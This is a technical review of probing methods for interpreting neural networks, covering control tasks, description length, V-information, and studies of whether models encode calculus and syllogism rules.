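In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

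The probes were tested on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The MLP in these results has one hidden layer, with 1,000 units by default.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted rank | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

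The linear probe and the MLP were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP could memorise nearly all of the random ones. The MLP's accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not help the MLP, whose selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

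Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's two contextual layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. If so, the higher accuracy need not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

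A control task for calculus could assign each expression a random operation as its label and keep that label wherever the expression appears. The test set must then share expressions with the training set, because a probe can do no better than chance on expressions that were not in its training data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that selectivity rewards probes for memorising badly, although memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. It also points out that a lookup table with no trained weights is the ideal solution to the control task. The objection is weaker for symbolic rules than for vocabulary, because a researcher looking for a rule wants to exclude a table that stores an operation for each familiar formula.

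A more serious problem is that control accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as the probe. Li and colleagues ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and then on a copy with random weights. Control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP. Pretraining had evidently made words easier to recognise, so the higher accuracy on GPT-2 should not be attributed to the probe.

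They also tested a third method, which trains a prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But when GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix's accuracy on real tags was 13.1%, close to the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%. By that measure, the prefix had learned the least by itself. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same vectors, as in Hewitt and Liang's table. When it differs between two layers or models, the cause could be either memorisation or the property of interest.

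### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how hard the labels are to learn. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey one.

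Their *online code* pays this cost indirectly. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are two equally common labels and 1,000 examples. If ten examples are enough to train a probe that gives every later label a probability of 0.99, the total is 10 bits for the first ten labels and about 14 for the other 990. If the labels are random, the total is at least about 1,000 bits.

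The *variational code* pays for the probe directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The code length is

KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term is the code length of the probe, and the second is the code length of the labels. A probe that needs many precisely set weights has a long code even if it predicts perfectly.

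Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). This makes sense, since a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But with the online code, the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. On the first contextual layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Across ten probe designs on the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

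The variational code also removed units that the probe did not need. On the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers began with 1,000 units each. The probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of them, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Code length therefore reflects both whether a small probe is enough and whether a few examples are enough, which researchers had tested by hand. A short code shows that the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, but the pattern may be a confound such as text length.

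### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection to probing. If a probe measures how much information a vector R contains about a label T, the natural quantity is their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The model computes its vectors from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information about the label (the *data-processing inequality*). Hence I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences give the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, and the two quantities are equal. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and the researcher knows this before training any probe.

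The same argument applies to rules. The text of a syllogism determines its form, so any encoding that keeps sentences distinct contains the form, even if the network has random weights. A language VAE may be an exception, because sampling a latent code can lose part of the input. A probe's cross-entropy is never lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the best-performing probe, however complex, gives the most accurate estimate, and that asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task poses a false dichotomy.

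Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that probes measure something else in practice. They trained MLP probes for parts of speech in 11 languages, on vectors from multilingual BERT and on fastText vectors, which ignore the sentence around a word. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's, because each BERT vector identifies the word it came from. But the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and they recommend that future work define *ease of extraction* more rigorously.

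Ease of extraction is also the standard reply to their objection. Alain and Bengio had already illustrated it by comparing a picture of a lion with the same picture written as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion in time to escape. In their tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe's error fell from 99% on the input to 31% after the last block of layers. The layers added no information about the images but made the class much easier to extract.

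Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make this precise with *V-information*, a measure that Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest cross-entropy that any of its members can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log f[R](T)]

V-information is H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), where H_V(T) is the corresponding uncertainty without the vector. In the exclusive-or example, with four equally common cases, the mutual information between (a, b) and the label is 1 bit. The V-information for linear probes is 0, because no linear probe has a lower cross-entropy than guessing. Adding the coordinate ab raises it to 1 bit. Computation can therefore increase V-information, although it cannot increase mutual information, and a linear probe estimates how much of this computation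 the model has already done. The choice of V is a hypothesis about how the model encodes the label, so an MLP that succeeds where a linear probe fails supports a different hypothesis from the linear one.

Even untrained layers can make a probe more accurate. Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, and its random layers reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. A probe of a trained model, like a plot, therefore needs to be compared with one of an untrained model.

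Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline B and another on B together with the hidden state, then subtract the first score from the second. For syllogisms, B could be the average of the word vectors, and the difference would show what the hidden state adds beyond the vocabulary. Training the second probe on the hidden state alone would penalise the hidden state for losing information that B already supplies. In ELMo, using the input layer as B halved the first contextual layer's lead over the second for coarse part-of-speech tags, from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

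### From a decodable label to an organised rule

If a linear probe predicts the operation on held-out examples much better than always guessing the most common answer would, and better than the same probe does on an untrained model, the label is decodable from the trained model's vectors. High selectivity or a short code makes it less likely that the probe has just memorised the examples. Such results support the first of the three claims about rules, for the model, layer and kind of text tested, but they don't show that the model uses the label.

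To support the second claim, that the representation is organised as a rule, researchers need at least to test the probe on content absent from its training data. A random split usually leaves the same expressions or nouns in both training and test data, so a probe can score well by learning that formulas containing log K tend to appear with differentiation. A stricter test would train the probe on polynomials and test it on logarithms, or train it on syllogisms about animals and test it on syllogisms with invented nouns. Memorised associations with particular terms would not help the probe in either case.

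A probe also needs to be tested on new argument forms. No valid syllogism has two negative premises, so a dataset of valid syllogisms contains only three of the four cases in the exclusive-or table. On those three, the linear score a + b − 0.5, where a and b are 1 for a negative premise and 0 otherwise, correctly identifies every argument with exactly one negative premise, whatever its nouns. On an invalid argument with two negative premises, the score is 1.5, so the probe wrongly classifies the argument as having exactly one. The probe detects whether there is at least one negative premise, and only a form missing from the training data can reveal the difference.

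Even perfect transfer does not establish the second claim, because a probe that reads a one-hot label will transfer to any content without finding any calculus. A more direct test is to predict the result of the operation. The researcher fits a single matrix M that maps the vector of each function to the vector of its derivative, then applies M once to functions outside the training set and twice to predict second derivatives. In the toy code, M is the quarter turn, and it passes both tests. In 5,120 dimensions, a matrix can fit 750 linearly independent training vectors to any 750 targets exactly, so here too only results on held-out functions are evidence. The predictions must also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as returning the original vector unchanged, because a function and its derivative often share most of their symbols.

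## Models trained to encode mathematical and logical rules

A single transformation that maps functions to their derivatives, including functions outside the training data, would be evidence of an organised rule. Valentino and colleagues trained networks to learn such transformations for six operations at once. Zhang and colleagues trained a language VAE to separate its latent codes by rule, then looked for clusters. Both studies give the network the name of the rule, so a decodable label would be unsurprising. It is unclear whether training also produced something that works on new content.

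### Operations as transformations of a vector

Valentino and colleagues generated their data with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. They built 61,000 premises with two to five variables each and applied addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, differentiation and integration, which gave 1.7 million derivation steps. In every step the second operand is a single variable, as in "add z" or "differentiate with respect to z". They trained the networks on 12,800 of the premises, with 24 results for each premise, four per operation.

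An encoder maps a premise x to a vector eₓ and a result y to a vector e_y. Each operation also has a vector t. In the *projection* method, a linear layer takes t and eₓ joined end to end and predicts e_y. A linear layer acts on the two parts separately and adds the outcomes, so the prediction has the form

ê = W eₓ + vₜ

with one matrix W for all six operations and one offset vₜ for each. This is true whether t is a one-hot vector or a dense vector that the model learns. The *translation* method compares T eₓ with e_y + t, so its prediction amounts to

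ê = T eₓ − t

where T is a diagonal matrix for the operation. T rescales each coordinate and t shifts it.

During training, the model has to place its prediction closer to the correct result than to the results of other examples in the same batch of 64. Without these negative examples, the encoder could predict perfectly by mapping every expression to the same vector.

Neither projection nor translation can represent calculus exactly, whatever the encoder. In a projection model, the predicted derivative and integral differ by the same vector for every expression. The derivative of sin u is cos u and its integral is −cos u, while for −sin u the two results are swapped. The vector from −cos u to cos u would therefore have to equal its own negative, which is possible only if the two expressions have the same vector (or the same direction, if only directions have to match, as with cosine similarity).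 Translation rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, and a coordinate that returns to its starting value after four such steps has already returned after two. Differentiating sin u four times gives sin u again, so sin u and its second derivative, −sin u, would have the same vector. The toy code for calculus avoids both problems by using a rotation, which mixes the coordinates. High scores on the tests below can therefore only reflect approximate predictions that rank the candidates well.

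The model also never receives the operand, such as the variable to differentiate with respect to. For u + cos(log(−z + o)), a single prediction for "differentiate" has to lie near both the derivative with respect to u and the very different one with respect to z. Success requires recognising possible derivatives rather than computing a particular one, so it is not evidence of variable binding.

### What the retrieval tests measure

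Each test item consists of a premise, an operation and 24 candidate results, of which four are correct. In the *cross-operation* test, the 20 wrong candidates are results of the other five operations on the same premise. In the *intra-operation* test, they are results of the same operation on five other premises. The model ranks the candidates by their cosine similarity to its prediction. The score is mean average precision (MAP), which averages the precision at the rank of each correct candidate. For example, if the correct candidates rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 6th, the precisions are 1, 1, 1 and 4/6, which average 92%. A random ranking would score about 27% on average.

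The table gives the cross-operation score first and the intra-operation score second. GCN and GraphSAGE are graph networks that read an expression as a tree of operations. The other three encoders read it as a string of LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas.

| Encoder | Projection, one-hot | Projection, dense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.07 / 93.34 | 78.25 / 93.43 | 85.89 / 90.10 |
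| GraphSAGE | 83.89 / 93.00 | 81.05 / 93.18 | 88.15 / 90.68 |
| CNN | 69.61 / 92.43 | 82.57 / 92.62 | 84.72 / 90.17 |
| LSTM | 71.40 / 93.21 | 77.17 / 93.68 | 89.85 / 89.74 |
| Transformer | 49.35 / 91.66 | 71.51 / 92.23 | 86.64 / 90.93 |

The intra-operation scores are high everywhere, but a model can do well on this test without encoding the operation, because a result usually shares most of its symbols with its premise. In the projection models, the premise's vector was already much closer to the correct results than to the wrong ones before any transformation. The average gap in cosine similarity was 0.83 to 0.88, and applying the operation barely changed it.

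The cross-operation test is more demanding. Translation gave every encoder its best score, and the Transformer gained the most. The Transformer's improvement from 49.35 to 71.51 between the two kinds of projection must come from training, since both kinds can produce the same functions. Valentino and colleagues also found that projection models improved first on the intra-operation test and kept a constant gap between the two scores, while translation models improved quickly on the cross-operation test and then more gradually on the intra-operation test.

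Valentino and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that the transformations matter. In the cross-operation test, the average cosine similarity between a premise and its correct results before the transformation was no higher than between the premise and the wrong ones, with a gap of exactly 0.00 for all 15 models. Judging by the numbers, the test probably reuses the same 24 results for all six operations. If so, any encoder would show a gap of zero, because each result is correct for one operation and wrong for the other five, and the differences cancel in the average. The transformations still matter, because a model that ignores the operation ranks the results the same way for all six, and that ranking cannot be right for each.

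After the transformation, the gap was a poor guide to performance. The CNN with translation had a gap of only 0.05 and a MAP of 84.72, while the Transformer with one-hot projection had a gap of 0.17 and a MAP of 49.35. Valentino and colleagues show a two-dimensional projection of the space before and after the transformation. Ranking scores such as MAP are better evidence than the plot or the gap because they depend on whether each correct result ranks above the incorrect ones.

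Even so, surface features could explain much of the success. The wrong candidates never include an incorrect result of the right operation on the right premise, such as −cos u for the derivative of sin u. A model could therefore do well on both tests by recognising the premise from its symbols and a division from its fraction bar, without having learned which results are correct. In some of the data, two operations also give the same function. For example, integrating u + cos(log(−x + o)) with respect to r, which does not appear in the expression, gives ur + r cos(log(−x + o)), which is the premise multiplied by r. A model could tell this integral from the product only by how the result is written.

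### Repeated steps and longer expressions

Because a prediction is a vector in the same space as the premises, the model can use it as the premise for another operation. Valentino and colleagues tested up to six operations in a row on 2,700 examples, although the models had been trained only on single operations. At each step the model chose among five candidates, so chance accuracy was 20%. Accuracy fell with each step, but most encoders stayed well above chance. After six steps, the best model, an LSTM with translation, had an accuracy of up to 50%, about 15 percentage points higher than the best projection model.

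This is the strongest evidence in the study for an organised rule, because a list of memorised pairs would not let the model use the output of one step as the input of the next. However, two of the four wrong candidates come from other premises. A model that ruled those two out by their symbols and guessed among the remaining three would be right a third of the time, so the part of the 50% accuracy that plausibly reflects the operations is smaller than a comparison with the 20% chance rate suggests.

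In another experiment, the encoders were trained on premises with two variables and tested on longer ones. Scores dropped for all the encoders, though the graph networks did significantly better in the cross-operation test, probably because they receive the structure of the expression directly. None of the tests used unfamiliar symbols. Valentino and colleagues acknowledge that new symbols or operations would require retraining the models from scratch, since the networks only approximate an operation from a finite set of examples.

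### A language VAE with labelled rules

Zhang and colleagues worked with three kinds of reasoning. The mathematical data cover seven rules, including differentiation and integration, and the syllogisms cover 24 valid patterns. The third kind consists of ten types of everyday inference from short scientific explanations. In "argument substitution", for example, the premises "a scar on the knee is a kind of scar" and "a scar is an acquired characteristic" yield the conclusion that a scar on the knee is an acquired characteristic. There are about 28,000 mathematical examples and about 5,000 of each other kind. (A table in an earlier version of the paper lists 26 syllogistic patterns and eight inference types instead.)

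The study aims for control rather than generalisation. Zhang and colleagues want to write known patterns into a latent code that people can inspect and use to direct a model's output. A code that only identified the right pattern would be enough for this purpose. But they also interpret their clusters as signs of "rule-based learning" rather than memorisation, and that claim needs more evidence than a claim of control does.

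In an ordinary VAE, the encoder outputs a distribution with a mean and a spread for each number in the latent code, and a penalty keeps this distribution close to a fixed *prior*. Zhang and colleagues instead use a second encoder to compute the prior. Both encoders are copies of BERT, a Transformer that reads a whole text at once, and the latent code has 32 numbers.

For each target, consisting of a rule π and a premise x, training proceeds as follows.

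1. A keyword-based search method called BM25 retrieves 12 examples with the same rule and similar wording.
2. The *posterior encoder* reads the rule, premise and conclusion of each example. The average of the 12 resulting codes represents the target.
3. The *prior encoder* reads the rule and premise of the target, and a linear classifier tries to predict the rule from its code.
4. The decoder, a language model called Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, generates the conclusion c with the help of the averaged code.

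Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

L = −E[log p(π, x, c | z)] + β max(λ, KL(q(z | π, x, c) ‖ p(z | π, x))) + w · L_classifier

The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the example from the code z. The second penalises divergence between the posterior q and the prior p. The factor β repeatedly rises from 0 to 1 during training, and the penalty has no effect on training while the divergence is below λ. Both measures discourage the model from ignoring the code. The third term is the classifier's loss, weighted by w, which Zhang and colleagues set to 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1.

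The classifier reads only the prior encoder's codes, but it also affects the posterior encoder through the second term, which penalizes divergence between their distributions. If both distributions have a spread of 1 in every direction, this divergence is half the squared distance between their means. For example, if the classifier pushes the prior means for differentiation and integration 6 units apart, a posterior code halfway between them is 3 units from its prior mean and has a penalty of 4.5. A posterior code at its prior mean has no penalty, so the posterior codes tend to form the same clusters as the prior codes.

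The code z reaches the decoder through its attention layers. Each token has a query, which is compared with the keys of other tokens to set how much of each one's value the model takes in. Zhang and colleagues tried adding z to the queries, adding it to the keys and values, and appending it as an extra key and value. They recommend adding it to the queries, which gave the best results overall.

### Clusters that may echo the label

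PCA plots of the latent codes show clusters that correspond to the rules when the classifier weight is 1.0, but not when it is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues infer that, without strong supervision, the network relies on memorised combinations of words rather than rules.

A more modest explanation is that the clusters at 1.0 are copies of the label, which both encoders receive and the decoder has to reproduce. An encoder could make the classifier's loss almost zero by encoding the names of the seven mathematical rules in seven of its 32 numbers, without using any of the formulas. The name was also in the input at 0.1, where no clusters were visible, so including it is not enough to produce them. The clusters appear when training rewards the encoder more strongly for encoding the name, as expected if they are copies.

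Because the encoder and the linear classifier train together, the encoder can move each code to a position where the classifier gives it the training label. Together they could therefore fit even random labels, although each code has only 32 numbers. A linear classifier alone could not fit random labels to hundreds of fixed vectors of that size.

Research on image classifiers shows how readily this kind of training creates clusters. In *neural collapse*, a well-trained classification network gives nearly identical last-layer vectors to all training examples of a class. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes how these vectors concentrate at their class average, so that the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest average. The usual theoretical explanation treats the last-layer vectors as free variables and does not refer to the data.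 *Feature Collapse* (2023) accordingly calls neural collapse "mostly a task agnostic phenomenon". The arrangement of the class averages also resembles that of the labels. One-hot labels are at right angles to each other, and Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, prove for a simplified model with such labels and equally large classes that the averages are either equally spaced or at right angles, depending on how training penalises the classifier's offset.

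*Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) shows that a three-layer network can undergo neural collapse and still generalize, with near-zero test error, when the classes are well separated in the data. The theory does not apply directly to the language VAE, because the classifier's loss competes with two others and the codes are noisy. But it implies that tight clusters are the normal result of training on labels, so we would expect them whether or not the labels stand for rules.

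The missing control is to train the same system with arbitrary labels. One would replace each example's operation with one of seven meaningless names chosen at random, retrieve examples with the same name, and train at a weight of 1.0. If the codes still cluster as clearly, the clusters are not evidence about differentiation or syllogisms. They probably would, because the encoder only has to copy the name.

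A second control would keep the real labels for the classifier but remove them from the encoders' input. The encoders would then have to infer the rule from the text, although the wording could still reveal it. In the scientific explanations, for instance, two of the ten types are defined by characteristic words in the conclusion (Zhang, 2026, *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*). One covers conclusions such as "an example of a shelter is a raccoon living in a hollow log". An encoder that reads the conclusion can identify this type from the first few words.

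Zhang's thesis includes an experiment close to this control. Zhang trained T5, another language model, together with a classifier of inference types, once with the type in the encoder's input and once without it. Zhang reports that the types form partial clusters in PCA plots but gives no measure of how well they separate in either case, so the plots do not show how much information about the type the encoder extracted from the text itself.

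The absence of clusters when the classifier loss has a weight of 0.1 is just as hard to interpret. The rules may differ only in directions that PCA leaves out of the plot. Even perfectly separated clusters can be hard to see in a two-dimensional plot. If the averages for 24 syllogistic patterns are equally spaced, they vary equally in 23 directions, and any two of those contain only about 9% of the variation between patterns. Zhang and colleagues could have used their own classifier as a probe, but they do not report its accuracy at any weight.

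### Clusters and correct answers

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the percentage of correct conclusions does not rise with stronger supervision, although one would expect it to if clusters indicated that the system had learned rules. The table shows this percentage when the code is added to the queries. The second column of results is for a test set of expressions with variables that did not occur in training.

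| Setting | Mathematics | Mathematics, new variables | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without a latent code | 38.0 | 1.9 | 70 |
| VAE without a trainable prior | 38.9 | 2.0 | 92 |
| Classifier weight 0.5 | 66.4 | 1.9 | 86 |
| Classifier weight 1.0 | 50.6 | 2.1 | 33 |

At a weight of 1.0, where the plots show clear clusters, the system got 33% of the syllogisms right, far fewer than Qwen2.5 did without any latent code. Halving the weight raised this to 86%. The VAE without a trainable prior, which presumably also lacked the classifier, reached 92%. All the syllogism scores are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100, so the difference between 86% and 92% could easily be chance. The drop to 33% is too large to be chance, although one bad training run might explain it. But the other two ways of using the code both scored 0% on syllogisms at a weight of 1.0, and the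 lower weight gave higher accuracy in all six comparisons across the three methods and the two kinds of reasoning with accuracy scores.

The supervised prior did raise accuracy on mathematics, from 38.9% to 66.4% at a weight of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the regular form of mathematical expressions, which lets the model benefit from similar examples. Their comparison of retrieval methods supports this explanation. In runs without a trainable prior, choosing training examples at random instead of with BM25 lowered accuracy on mathematics from 38.9% to 30.2% with the code added to the queries, and from 52.9% to 6.1% with the code added to the keys and values. Since BM25 selects examples by shared words, much of the system's success seems to depend on having seen nearly the same expression before.

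The test with new variables is the closest to a direct check for a symbolic rule, and every version of the system failed it. Accuracy stayed near 2% at both weights, with and without the prior, and for all three ways of using the code. These scores are consistent with the VAEs getting 11 to 15 of 700 test examples right. The result shows that a system with clear clusters can be unable to apply its rules to unfamiliar symbols. It doesn't prove that the latent code contains no rule, because the fault may lie in the decoder. A decoder that has rarely produced a certain symbol might fail even with a perfect description of the rule.

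It also undermines the contrast between rule-based learning with clusters and memorisation without them. The main results table has no row for a weight of 0.1, so it remains untested whether the system without clusters performed worse or memorised more. Memorisation is also compatible with clusters, because a system that memorised a table for each rule could still identify the rule in its code. Such a system would fail on new variables, as the tested system did.

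Zhang and colleagues also report that the mathematical accuracy of Qwen2.5 without a latent code declined when the number of training examples per operation exceeded 2,000. They treat this as further evidence of memorisation, suggesting that greater variety disrupts the retrieval of memorised examples. However, more examples should also help a model that recalls similar ones, so the decline does not distinguish memorisation from rules. It could equally be a side effect of the training settings.

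Rule names work better for controlling a model's output. In experiments with T5 for the thesis, Zhang put the inference type at the start of the encoder's input. For the largest T5, this raised the similarity between generated and correct conclusions, measured by shared word sequences, from 0.57 to 0.67. Changing the type while keeping the premises also changed the conclusion. From "blacktop is made of asphalt concrete" and "asphalt has a smooth surface", the model generated "blacktop has a smooth surface" for property inheritance and "the blacktop is made of smooth surface" for argument substitution. The second conclusion follows the requested pattern but makes little sense, so the label can change the form of a conclusion without making the inference sound. In a larger test, GPT-4o judged that 63% of conclusions matched the requested type and that 67% were consistent with their premises.

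### The neural tangent kernel argument

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that supervision separates rules. It relies on the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much training on one example changes a network's output on another. For a network f with weights θ and a single output, the kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ ∇f(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to θ. A small training step of size η on example x′ changes the output for x by approximately −η Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′). If the two gradients are at right angles, the kernel is zero and the step leaves the output for x almost unchanged.

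Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the kernel stays constant during training if the network's layers are infinitely wide. Training then follows the mathematics of kernel regression, a well-understood method that predicts each output from the outputs of similar examples. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel varies as the weights change.

Zhang and colleagues define a separate kernel for each rule. They argue that the gradients for different rules are nearly orthogonal, so the function spaces that the kernels define are almost disjoint. They conclude that the encoder represents the rules in separate regions, which appear as clusters.

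The first step is an assumption. The paper says it holds "under idealised training", when the data for each rule are sufficiently distinct and the network has enough capacity, but does not derive it from these conditions. Differentiation and integration share many subtasks, such as recognising variables and parsing brackets, and a network that learned each subtask only once would have overlapping gradients for the two rules. Such sharing is arguably desirable in a system that has learned calculus.

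The second step does not follow from the first. Suppose a network computes f(x, i) = wᵢᵀx, with separate weights wᵢ for each rule i. The gradients for two rules involve different weights, so they are at right angles. But the kernel within each rule is xᵀx′, and the two function spaces are identical. The third step fails in the same example, because if training gives both rules the same weights, their outputs are identical and there are no clusters.

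Clusters can also form without orthogonal gradients. Suppose a network has one weight b and outputs b for differentiation and −b for integration. The gradients are 1 and −1, so they point in opposite directions, but increasing b can move the outputs arbitrarily far apart. Orthogonal gradients mean that learning one rule does not disturb another, which is a different property from having separate representations.

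Another difficulty is that the regression formula in the argument needs a correct value for each output of the network. Here the network is the encoder, whose outputs are latent codes, and training provides correct conclusions as text but no correct codes. In the thesis, Zhang acknowledges that the theory assumes infinitely wide networks, which may make the framework less reliable for real ones.

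Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between gradients for different rules in the last layer of the posterior encoder. Most similarities were close to zero at a classifier weight of 1.0, and more of them were high at 0.1. This is evidence that supervision changes how the rules share the network's weights, but values near zero are also typical of unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions. Two random gradients for a layer with a million weights would have a cosine similarity of around 0.001. The rule's name is also in the input, so arbitrary names might separate the gradients just as well, and this measurement needs the same control as the clusters.

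Zhang and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers (MLPs) of Qwen2.5 separate the rules better than its attention layers do. Their measure sums the similarities between gradients for the same rule. A high value shows that examples of one rule affect the weights in similar ways, but it does not show that the layers separate the rules, because gradients for different rules could be just as similar to each other.

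## Probes for logic and calculation in models not trained on rule labels

Valentino and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues gave their networks the name of the rule during training. General-purpose language models such as Qwen and LLaMA learn from ordinary text, and researchers assign the rule labels only when they study the hidden states. So clusters or accurate probes in these models can't be copies of a label given during training. But they can still reflect the wording of the text or the answer the model is about to give.

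### Validity and plausibility in syllogisms

People tend to judge an argument valid when they find its conclusion believable, a bias psychologists call a content effect. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied this bias in ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They suspected that the models represent "valid" and "true" with similar directions.

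Their 1,280 syllogisms use ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions are true in the real world ("Some dogs are canines") and half are false ("Some dogs are cats"). A model answers "valid" or "invalid", either at once (zero-shot) or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). In a separate task, it judges 1,056 conclusions, shown without premises, as "true" or "false".

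The content effect compares accuracy A across four groups of syllogisms:

CE = ½ [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]

The content effect is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if the model judges by plausibility alone. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent for four of the models, and the content effect under both kinds of prompt.

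| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE, zero-shot | CE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 0.418 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.348 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 0.213 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0.063 | 0.064 |

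A model can score well on this task without checking whether the conclusion follows. The two premises can be combined in 64 ways. In the dataset, 27 of these combinations appear only with valid conclusions and the other 37 only with invalid ones, so the premises alone determine the correct answer. Two negative premises never yield a valid conclusion, and neither do two premises with "some". These two rules identify 28 of the 37 invalid combinations. Calling everything else valid would give an average accuracy of 88% across the four groups, with no content effect. Of the ten models, only Qwen3-32B exceeded that accuracy zero-shot.

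To find a direction for validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the last token before the answer, then subtracted the mean for "invalid" answers from the mean for "valid" ones. They computed a plausibility vector the same way from the true-or-false task. For both vectors, they grouped the hidden states by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones, because they wanted to find out what the model treats as valid or true.

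This choice limits what the vectors can establish. In the final layer, the formula for next-word prediction gives

log [P(valid | x) / P(invalid | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(valid) − γ(invalid))

so the sign of a linear function of the hidden state determines which of the two words is more probable. A linear probe for the model's answer can therefore succeed in that layer however the model arrived at the answer. The vectors support the first claim about rules, decodability, but the label they decode is the coming answer, and in the zero-shot setting this often differs from the argument's actual validity.

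The validity and plausibility vectors were similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B over the layers where steering worked well. A three-dimensional PCA plot of layer 50 of Qwen2.5-32B also shows that the direction from "invalid" to "valid" is roughly parallel to the direction from "false" to "true". As controls, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed vectors for harmful versus harmless requests, and for whether one term is broader or narrower than another. The average similarity of these vectors to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the alignment isn't common to all tasks with two possible answers.

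The directions may align simply because "valid" and "true" are similar words, as are "invalid" and "false", and the controls don't rule this out. If late hidden states mostly reflect the word the model is about to produce, the directions would align even if the model assessed arguments and facts separately. A researcher could test this by having the model answer with arbitrary letters and swapping the letters' meanings between prompts.

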